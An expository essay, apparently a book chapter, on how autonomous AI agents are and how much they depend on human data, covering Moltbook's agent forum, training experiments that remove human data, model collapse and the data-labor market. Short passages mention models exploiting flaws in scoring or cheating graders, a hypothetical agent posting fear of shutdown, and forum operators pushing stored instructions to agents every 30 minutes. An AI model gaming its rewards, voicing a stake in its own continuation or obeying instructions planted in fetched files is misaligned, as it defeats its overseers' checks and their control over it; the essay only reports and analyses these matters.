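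Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do the work. In a typical session, a person wrote about four messages, and Claude took about 10 actions in response to each.

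Agents did more per prompt when the user knew the subject, taking about 12 actions for an expert and about five for a novice. Novices' sessions met the strictest measure of success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Good instructions at the start seem to let the agent do more before it needs another prompt. But a model rated each user's expertise from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly may have made its user look more expert.

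The June study and the February figures on turns both leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. The company's best data therefore mostly excludes the agents that work with the least supervision.

### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Outsiders have much less information. Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. Most of these agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a user's files and accounts and runs it on a schedule. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some wrote about being conscious, founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity."

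Security researchers at Wiz then discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that a person could also post as any agent. Some of the "agents" may therefore have been people typing, much as people had placed Nate's orders.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent checks the forum at regular intervals, Li reasoned, but a person may prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between each agent's posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean:

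CoV = *σ* / *μ*

Suppose two agents each post six times, with an average gap of four hours:

- The regular agent's gaps are 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 hours. Their standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the CoV is 0.63 / 4, or about 0.16.
- The irregular agent's gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours. Their standard deviation is 6 hours, so the CoV is 6 / 4, or 1.5.

Li classed agents with a coefficient of variation below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. The method requires at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had that many. Of those, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

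Li also traced six viral themes to their earliest posts, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with agents above the upper cutoff, and hostility to humans began with one in the middle range. Li couldn't classify the agents that started the other two themes, which were claims about secret languages and posts about "my human". Moltbook's own instructions had suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

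This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 15.3 percent of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51 percent of the time (0.847⁴). Li also thought the first consciousness post was too sophisticated for "an untrained system", but Moltbook's agents ran on trained language models, which write such essays easily. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provided better evidence when he found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook.

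### What else makes timing irregular

An agent can post irregularly without a person prompting it. Li acknowledges that hosting problems or a configured personality could cause this. Li also writes that agents decide at each check whether to post, so an agent may check on schedule and post nothing.

Those skipped posts can raise the CoV considerably. If an agent posts at each scheduled check with probability *p*, independently of what it did before, the CoV of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*) in the long run. An agent that posts at half its checks would have a CoV of about 0.71, in the middle range, even if no human had intervened. Its CoV would fall below 0.5 only if it posted at more than three-quarters of its checks.

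Li's assumption of at least four hours between checks is also in doubt. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), Moltbook instructed agents to check every 30 minutes. The agents that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but a four-hour schedule allows only six checks.

Bursts of posts followed by silence raise the CoV, so Li's method counts them as a sign of human influence. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of an online marketplace, treats bursts as a sign of software. One account there posted 20 job offers with a median gap of 28 seconds. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) documented a spam campaign on Moltbook that made 4,999 posts in one minute. Li's method classed a group of posts with the campaign's slogan as highly irregular and therefore human-influenced. A person presumably started the script but could not have prompted 4,999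 posts a minute one at a time.

Li's other signals don't support the classification. Promotional language and phrases about completing a task, which might suggest that an owner had given an order, had almost no association with timing (Cramér's V was 0.04, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). Li concludes that timing and content capture separate kinds of human influence, but the result would look the same if one of them didn't capture human influence.

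Other estimates are much lower. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, estimated that 15 to 20 percent of active posters had some human steering. They based this on posting patterns and profile disclosures after removing automated spam, but gave few details. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, applied a CoV cutoff to 10,659 agents and flagged 20.1 percent. But at least half of those agents had posted no more than twice, so they had no gaps to compare. None of these figures refutes Li's, because nobody has tested any of the methods on agents whose owners' involvement was known.

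### What the shutdown adds

Li relies mainly on a natural experiment. Moltbook went offline on January 31 because of the security breach and returned on February 3. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after its return, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that the human-influenced agents came back first, as expected if their owners were paying attention.

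But Moltbook had reset every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect all of them. An agent's quick return shows that its owner was attentive, but not whether the owner was prompting its posts. The paper also contradicts itself. Li explains the autonomous share's rise to 47.9 percent between February 3 and 6 by saying that agents on a schedule "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before human operators did.

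The shutdown may also have distorted the classification. Li calls it a 44-hour outage, although the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for all fourteen days of the study, except during the outage, would have one 68-hour gap among 67 four-hour gaps, which gives a CoV of about 1.6. With a 44-hour gap, the CoV would be just over 1. Either way, this perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced, and Li describes no step for removing the outage. This may partly explain why the autonomous share was 39.3 percent in the last few days of the study, when there was no outage, but only 15.3 percent over the full period.

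Viral material also fell after the restart. Anti-human posts dropped from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of the total, which Li takes as a sign that people had been promoting them. That is plausible, but "my human" posts fell by almost three-quarters too, and Li attributes that to a disruption in Moltbook's automated suggestions. The firmest conclusion from the shutdown is that agents still depended on their owners, since even an agent that had written every post itself couldn't log back in without its owner.

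### Prompting, configuring and training

Even a perfect test for live prompting would miss much of an owner's influence. Each time an OpenClaw agent wakes, it loads text files that describe its character, its memories and what to do next. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes the start of the standard character file, SOUL.md: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If the agent then writes about discovering its identity, it is following a person's lead, even if nobody is prompting it at the time.

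In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how much these files matter. They ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, waking each one about every 20 minutes, and changed one part of the setup at a time. With the same model but different SOUL.md files, the average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words. The agent that averaged 9 words had instructions to speak rarely. With the same files but different models, the range was 92 to 216 words. Each setup had only one agent, so small differences could be due to chance, but a difference as large as 9 to 261 words is hard to explain by chance.

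10a Labs calls this arrangement "delegated agency" and concludes that Moltbook's agents are "not fully autonomous", because people wrote the files that set their beliefs and tone. That is right if autonomy means choosing one's own goals. But Wilson and colleagues' agents had high operational autonomy, at least for the easy task of posting on a forum. Each completed about 400 sessions, and people stepped in mainly to restart those that ran into technical limits.

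Owners may also shape an agent without meaning to. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' activity on Twitter and found a correlation for 37 of 43 features, including topics, mood and punctuation. The correlations were weak, typically around 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They held even for agents without a public biography, so Luo and colleagues suspect that agents pick up habits from their owners' chats and documents. The researchers couldn't rule out written instructions, because the configuration files are private.

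Suppose an agent posts that it is afraid of being switched off. Its owner may have just asked for the post, or may have given the agent an anxious personality months ago and forgotten about it. Or the model may have learned such lines from novels about frightened robots.

If the owner asked for the post, it wouldn't exist without live human help. A configuration file is also part of the agent's present environment, *E*, but the person who wrote it doesn't have to be there, so the agent would stay anxious even while the owner is away. The novelists' influence is in the model's weights, *W*, and they can't withdraw it.

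Configuration gives people lasting control over an agent without further work. An owner who dislikes the anxious posts can edit one file and change the agent's behavior the next time it runs, while changing what the model learned requires more training. According to *Form Without Function*, agents fetched instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carried them out, which gave the forum's operators similar power over many agents at once. Harmful instructions are also more dangerous when they are stored this way, because they keep working after their authors have left.

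Researchers can seldom tell from public posts alone which kind of influence they are seeing. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) studied Moltbook in April and May and looked for posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as what they are owed. Only 26 of 227 accounts wrote any, and two of them wrote 44 percent of these posts. Cha and Kim couldn't determine whether those accounts had unusual prompts or training, or even confirm that all the accounts were AI. An owner's chat history with the agent would show whether anyone had asked for a particular post, and rerunning the same model with a different SOUL.md would show how much of the agent's character came from that file.

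## Training experiments that remove human data

Researchers can edit a configuration file to see how much of an agent's behavior comes from it, but to see how much comes from annotators, they have to train a system without the annotators' data and compare it with one trained on that data. Several laboratories have done this since 2017, mostly to avoid the cost and limits of human examples, but their results also test the origin argument.

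If an AI system's independence comes from the people who labeled its data, training a system without their work should remove most of that independence. A small drop would not be enough to show that the independence came from labeling, because almost any useful data improves a system a little.

This prediction follows only from the origin argument. Training experiments can't settle a charge of impersonation or continuing dependence, because both concern help that people give while a system runs.

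Most of the experiments score a system by the share of games, problems or errands it completes without help. This share is a rough measure of operational autonomy because the tasks are short and people set up the conditions in advance.

### Go without human games

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned to imitate human play from 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves. AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, skipped the human games and started by playing random moves.

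*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned. A neural network took the board position as input, suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program used those suggestions to run 1,600 simulations before each move and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search program's choices and the winner, which made the next searches stronger. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

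AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. That score is weak evidence about the value of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 1,200-point lead should win 99.9 percent of games, so the new design alone could explain the score.

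A fairer comparison used a network of the same design that learned to predict the moves in human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master used the same design and algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but learned from human games before self-play. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training. Master also relied on features of the board that engineers had defined by hand, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. Still, AlphaGo Zero should have lost badly if human games were the source of the program's ability.

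Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the project's long-standing ambition was superhuman performance "with no human input". But people gave the program the rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the 19-by-19 board, and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched or beat earlier systems at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules when planning its moves, though it still needed an outside signal of who had won.

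Go is unusually easy to learn without human data because a program can use the rules to determine who won each game. There is no comparable set of rules for determining whether a chatbot has given good advice.

### Chatbots with fewer human labels

The best evidence that annotators matter comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. The reinforcement learning (RLHF) used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

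Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. So a few tens of thousands of labels improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Most of the judges came from the group that had labeled the training data, but people who had labeled none of it preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

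However, the contractors can't have taught the model most of what it knew. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although the contractors' data contained very few examples of either. Training on their labels initially lowered its scores on some standard language tests. The labels seem to have changed how the model used abilities it had mostly acquired from pretraining text.

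Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described in *Constitutional AI* how they trained a model without one kind of human label. Anthropic had been paying people to say which of two answers was less harmful. The researchers instead gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking a neighbor's wifi. They had it criticize each answer according to a written principle and rewrite it, then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers according to the same principles, and its choices replaced the human harm labels in reinforcement learning.

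About ten principles replaced the usual tens of thousands of human labels for harm. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on such labels, partly because it explained its refusals instead of evading the question. But people still supplied the labels for helpfulness, wrote many of the provocative prompts and judged the results. The model used as a judge had also learned about harm from human writing. The experiment shows that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without anyone labeling harmful answers. It provides little evidence about operational autonomy, because the assistant only had to hold a conversation.

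### Reasoning without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built by taking a pretrained model and training it to solve problems with verifiable rewards, without demonstrations. The model attempted each question 16 times.

Training compared each attempt with the others on the same question. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

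*A* = (*r* − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whatever method they used. (DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.)

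The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human contestant. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. The comparison is clean because the same model was tested before and after training, and the training included no demonstrations.

Human data helped fix flaws in R1-Zero's output, which mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make its successor, R1, DeepSeek had annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. Another model imitated their rewrites to produce more, and people checked the results. An intermediate version trained on thousands of these examples scored 71.7 percent on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with R1-Zero's 46.6. But it scored only 59.0 on AIME, down from R1-Zero's 77.9,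 a drop DeepSeek attributes to the small dataset. After further training, the finished R1 scored 83.3 on IF-Eval and 79.8 on AIME.

The additional data helped much more with following instructions than with mathematics. Programming results were mixed. R1-Zero fixed 43.2 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, close to R1's 49.2 percent. On Aider-Polyglot, another programming test, R1-Zero scored only 12.2 percent and R1 scored 53.3. DeepSeek credits part of that improvement to added programming data. R1 also had more reinforcement learning, so the gap doesn't reflect only what people contributed. Still, an agent that ignores the required format or misreads a request won't finish many jobs alone, and human data is one way to correct those errors.

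### A model that writes its own problems

R1-Zero still practiced on problems that people had collected, including 26,000 in mathematics. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had the model write the problems too. Their training loop uses short computer programs and works roughly like this:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input. For example, the program might sort a list of numbers and drop the smallest, and the input might be 3, 1, 2.
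2. Software runs the program twice. It throws the problem out if the program crashes, uses forbidden commands or gives two different results. Otherwise the result, here 2, 3, becomes part of the answer key.
3. The model tries to solve the problem with one part missing. It may have to predict the result, find an input that produces the result, or reconstruct the program from examples.
4. Software checks each solution. A correct one earns a reward of 1.
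5. The model also earns a reward for having written the problem, equal to 1 minus its average success rate at solving it. A problem that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts earns 0.75. One that it always solves, or never solves, earns nothing.
6. Training adjusts the model's weights toward the rewarded problems and solutions, and the loop starts again.

The researchers supplied a single starter program, which returned its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it.

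The best self-taught version with 7 billion weights averaged 50.4 on tests of programming and mathematics. The best comparable model that had practiced on human-selected problems, 57,000 of them, averaged 48.6. But the first began as a model specialized in code and the second as a general one. When Zhao and colleagues applied their method to the general model, the resulting model averaged about 46.8, which is below 48.6 but slightly above the 46.3 of another model that had practiced on 8,500 human-selected problems. When both started from Meta's Llama, the self-taught version scored 19.2 and one trained on human-selected problems scored 20.5.

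Models trained on problems they wrote themselves did about as well as models trained on human-selected problems, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. If the ability to work alone came from the human-selected problems, the self-taught models should have stayed near their starting scores.

### Agents that set their own tasks

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can carry out a series of actions, which mathematics problems don't show. It used three simulated environments. In AppWorld an agent runs errands across several apps, in ALFWorld it does household chores described in text, and in ScienceWorld it performs simple science experiments. Preparing tasks for such environments is slow. AppWorld's creators reported that generating its data took five months of human effort.

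Liu and colleagues used two copies of a pretrained model. One, the proposer, explored the environment, acted in it and wrote a task describing what it had done. Software saved the state of the environment at the end and at any intermediate steps the proposer marked. The other copy, the solver, then had to reach the same final state from the task description alone. The proposer received the highest reward for tasks that the solver completed about half the time.

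Explorer-Zero gave its solver partial credit for intermediate steps, which addressed a weakness of verifiable reward. If all 16 of R1-Zero's attempts at a question failed, they received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from that question. Explorer-Zero's solver received a higher reward for a failed attempt that found the right app than for one that didn't.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the official tests. The AppWorld agent used a model with 30 billion weights, and the other two used one with 4 billion.

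| Environment | Before this training | Self-set tasks only | Human-made tasks only | Self-set, then human-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 25.2 | 59.7 | 62.7 | 69.2 |
| ALFWorld | 17.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 | 98.6 |
| ScienceWorld | 7.0 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

In every environment, agents improved more when trained on human-made tasks than on tasks they set themselves. Self-set tasks still produced 92 percent as much improvement in AppWorld, 86 percent in ALFWorld and 84 percent in ScienceWorld. In AppWorld, scores rose from 25.15 to 59.67 with self-set tasks and to 62.65 with human-made ones. Agents trained on both did best, but they also trained for longer, which may explain some of their advantage.

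This is the most direct test of the prediction, because the agents had to take many steps without help. Removing the human-made tasks lowered their scores by 3 to 11 percentage points.

### Training without human text

All of these language models had been trained on a vast amount of human writing beforehand. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) removed that as well. It started with two models with random weights. A generator wrote small programs for a very simple imaginary computer, and a learner tried to predict the bytes they produced. The generator earned a reward when its programs taught the learner something that built on its recent progress. It earned little for random noise, which is hard to predict but teaches nothing lasting.

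The researchers then tested the learner on English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily with the amount of computation *C*, following the curve

*L* = *E* + *AC*<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *L* is the prediction error, *E* is a floor that more computation doesn't remove, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to the results. The values of *α*, which determine how fast the error above the floor shrinks, were comparable to those for models trained directly on natural data. When the programs came from a fixed random source instead of the generator, improvement was much slower.

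The learner probably learned general patterns such as repetition and nesting, which occur in both sentences and melodies. It could not have learned facts such as that Paris is in France. It can't follow instructions, so it is far from being an agent. Cowsik and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and it shows that some useful learning needs no human text.

### What people still supplied

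| System | Human data removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Games | Rules, scoring, board layout and symmetries |
| Constitutional AI | Harm labels | Pretraining text, principles, helpfulness labels, provocative prompts |
| R1-Zero | Demonstrations of reasoning | Pretraining text, most of the questions, answer keys and tests |
| Absolute Zero | Demonstrations and problem sets | A pretrained model, a program runner, three problem types, a starter program |
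| Explorer-Zero | Demonstrations, tasks and their checks | A pretrained model, simulated environments, rules for rejecting bad tasks |
| Self-play pretraining | All training data | The imaginary computer, the reward, settings tuned on web text and DNA |

In every case people also chose the goal and designed the learning algorithm. Cowsik and colleagues tried several rewards at small scale before settling on one. People are gradually moving from supplying examples to building the environments where models practice, and models have begun to do some of that building too. Liu and colleagues mention SPADE, a 2026 system in which models create the practice environments, and J-Zero, which uses a trained judge for open-ended tasks.

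Using fewer annotators also gives people fewer chances to influence how a model behaves. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, and they called for safety-aware training. The checks in Explorer-Zero measure whether an agent completed a task, not whether the task was safe. An agent trained on little human data could therefore be quite independent and harder to trust.

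### When models learn from their own output

Some evidence suggests that developers can't do without human data for long. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the result as a gradual loss of information about the real data, which researchers call model collapse.

Suppose, for example, that one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance (0.999<sup>1000</sup>) that none of them mentions the disease, in which case the successor never learns about it and can't pass it on. As this repeats with each new model, rare topics disappear one after another while common ones survive.

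Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that this depends on throwing the old data away. In a simple statistical model that they analyzed, replacing the data at each generation makes the error grow in proportion to *n*, the number of generations:

error = *n* × *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

Here *d* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, *T* is the number of examples and *σ*² measures the noise in them. With *d* = 10, *T* = 111 and *σ*² = 1, the error is 0.1 after one generation and 1.0 after ten. If each generation instead adds its output to the existing data, the real sentence about the rare disease stays in the data and the error soon levels off.

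*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* points out that even when the old data is kept, too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than real data alone. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) cites a proof that collapse is unavoidable when models train only on synthetic data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes research in which regularly adding new real data prevented collapse.

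AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept getting better, unlike the models in collapse experiments. Those experiments train a model to copy earlier output, including its mistakes, while self-play has an outside check on what is worth learning. The rules of Go determined who won each game. DeepMind's software also let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against the current best network.

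Self-training can fail without a good check. In one variant of Explorer-Zero, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the solver's most common result counted as the right answer. In ScienceWorld, that agent completed 4.8 percent of tasks after training, down from 7.0 percent before.

Reliable checks exist for Go and for much of programming, but not for essays or medical advice. DeepSeek still used human annotation for tasks that it couldn't score reliably, and limited reinforcement learning on them to a few hundred steps, because a model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Training for such tasks still requires people, which limits how self-sufficient AI development can be, but this doesn't mean that a finished model needs their help.

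### Drawing out abilities the model already had

Yue and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that training by verifiable reward mostly makes a model better at using abilities it acquired in pretraining. The trained models did better than their base models, the pretrained models they started from, when both had a single attempt at each problem, but the base models solved at least as many problems when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities "remain bounded by those of their base models".

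If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Training might raise its success rate on the first attempt to 90 percent without enabling it to solve any new problems.

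Some later evidence supports this view. Zhao and colleagues' method helped more when the starting model was better. It raised the average score of a 14-billion-weight code model from 40.1 to 53.3, but Llama's only from 16.0 to 19.2. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero had been trained on plenty of reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

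By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the training follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that the limit might come from poor exploration or a lack of repeated interaction with an environment. Explorer-Zero provides that interaction, and its gains are large. But its scores don't show whether the original model would have succeeded given hundreds of attempts, so it's unclear whether training added new abilities. AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go from random weights, which shows that reinforcement learning in general isn't limited to drawing out abilities a model already has.

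Even if Yue and colleagues are right about language models, drawing out an existing ability can make a system much more autonomous. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts needs a person or software to recognize the right answer. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it has a 36 percent chance of finishing 20 steps without help. At 99 percent per step, its chance is 82 percent. Training by verifiable reward can produce that kind of gain without demonstrations.

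If most of a model's reasoning ability comes from pretraining, as their finding suggests, that ability depends mainly on the people who wrote the pretraining text rather than on annotators.

### Which claims the experiments can refute

The results fit the claim that human data makes AI systems somewhat better at working alone, but they contradict the stronger claim that annotation is what makes these systems act independently. Human-made tasks raised scores in all three of Liu and colleagues' environments, and InstructGPT shows that a small amount of annotation can greatly affect whether a model does what people ask.

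People still built DeepSeek's computers, wrote the text its model learned from and decided that it should practice mathematics, and a critic could cite these contributions as evidence against autonomy. But if any human contribution counts against autonomy, no experiment could ever support it, because somebody has to set up the experiment. The critic's claim would then fail the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory rule out some possible observation.

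The claim could still be right as a definition, or useful as a reminder to credit the people involved, but it can't help anyone predict what a system will do. It applies equally to a thermostat and to an agent that can work all night, so a company can't use it to decide which of them to leave unattended.

Critics can make the claim testable by naming a particular human contribution and saying what a system couldn't do without it. They could claim, for example, that no AI agent will manage ordinary office work unless it has learned from human writing. These experiments don't contradict that, and it may well be true, since an agent has to learn English from somewhere to understand a request in English. Critics could also claim that AI systems won't improve much at writing or giving advice without human judges. An experiment could refute that claim by training one model with an automated judge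 and another on human ratings, then asking readers who took no part in the training to compare the two models' work.

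## How much human labor AI developers buy now

AI developers are buying more human data, even though researchers have shown that models can learn from less of it. Mercor is a San Francisco company that pays professionals to train and test AI models. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue grew from $1 million at the end of 2023 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualized revenue extrapolates revenue from a short recent period to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the revenue in its yearly accounts.

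### What the sellers earn

Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI are private companies, so most figures about them come from leaks, outside estimates or the companies themselves. For Surge, Sacra's *Surge AI* gives an estimate for 2024, and *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives an unsourced figure for 2025. The figure for Scale comes from TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025).

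| Company | Period | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion, annualized |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614 million |
| Mercor | October 2026 | $3 billion, annualized |

Mercor's figure for the first half of 2026 is the most reliable, because The Information took it from a financial document. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes that report in Chinese. About 91 percent of the revenue came from companies that build large general-purpose models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or $2.3 million a day. This is consistent with *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026), in which two Mercor employees wrote in May that the company was paying out over $2 million a day. The daily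 payout was $1.5 million in October 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor raises $350M Series C at $10B valuation* (2025).

A company's network can be much larger than its active workforce. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* of "more than five million experts in our network", but Brazeal and Shimozawa counted only a little over 30,000 contractors active each week in May. Those contractors earned about $14 million a week in total, or roughly $470 each. If the average pay was $50 an hour, they worked about nine hours a week on average and together did the work of about 7,000 full-time employees. According to AI Engineer, Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, estimated in 2025 that his company worked with more than a million contractors. That number probably also includes many people who work only occasionally.

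These revenue figures leave out other sellers, such as Turing and Handshake, and the people whom AI developers employ directly. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, and one supplier reported that laboratories were doing substantially more of this work themselves. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) cites a consultancy that estimated the whole data-labeling market at $3.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to grow to more than $17 billion within five years.

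### From labels to simulated workplaces

According to a Mercor speaker in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, laboratories began moving around 2024 from low-skilled workers, whose examples the model copied, to engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers. These experts write problems for the model to practice on and rules for grading its attempts. In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practice in.

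Barber and Denain's interviews show how such training works:

1. Programmers build a copy of a workplace tool, such as a spreadsheet program or a financial data terminal.
2. Someone who knows the job writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region, along with a way to grade the result.
3. Other people check that the task is possible and that the model can't get a high grade by cheating. This usually takes many rounds.
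4. The model attempts the task many times. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.
5. Once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time, the developer may discard the task and use harder ones.

A task typically cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, while one interviewee estimated that a good replica of a complex product such as Slack cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights made a purchase four to five times as expensive.

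Experts earn far more than other data workers. In October 2025 a Venezuelan worker in Colombia told the news agency AFP that she earned between 5 and 25 cents a task, while Scale's subsidiary Outlier was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for specialists. By October 2026 some experts were earning $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), though the work was insecure. The American data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed in 2025 were paid for a median of only 29 hours a week, at $15 an hour.

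Some generalists lost their jobs. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, and planned to hire ten times as many specialists. The same month, Wired reported that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had dismissed more than 200 people who rated and improved Google's AI products. Internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train an automatic replacement. These cuts may mean that general annotation is becoming less valuable, but companies also cut staff to save money, and GlobalLogic's workers were in a dispute over pay.

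### Total labor, labor's share and labor per unit of capability

People who cite this industry's growth often confuse three quantities: the total human labor that developers buy, labor's share of the cost of developing a model, and the labor needed for a given improvement in capability. Labor's share falls if spending on computing grows faster than spending on labor. The total can rise while the other two fall, as a rough calculation for 2024 and 2025 shows.

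Surge and Mercor together earned about $1.23 billion in 2024 and $1.76 billion in 2025. OpenAI's spending on research and development rose from $7.81 billion to $19.18 billion, according to TechSpot. The audited figures first appeared in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The calculation uses Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it as the measure of capability. That rate doubled between August and December 2025.

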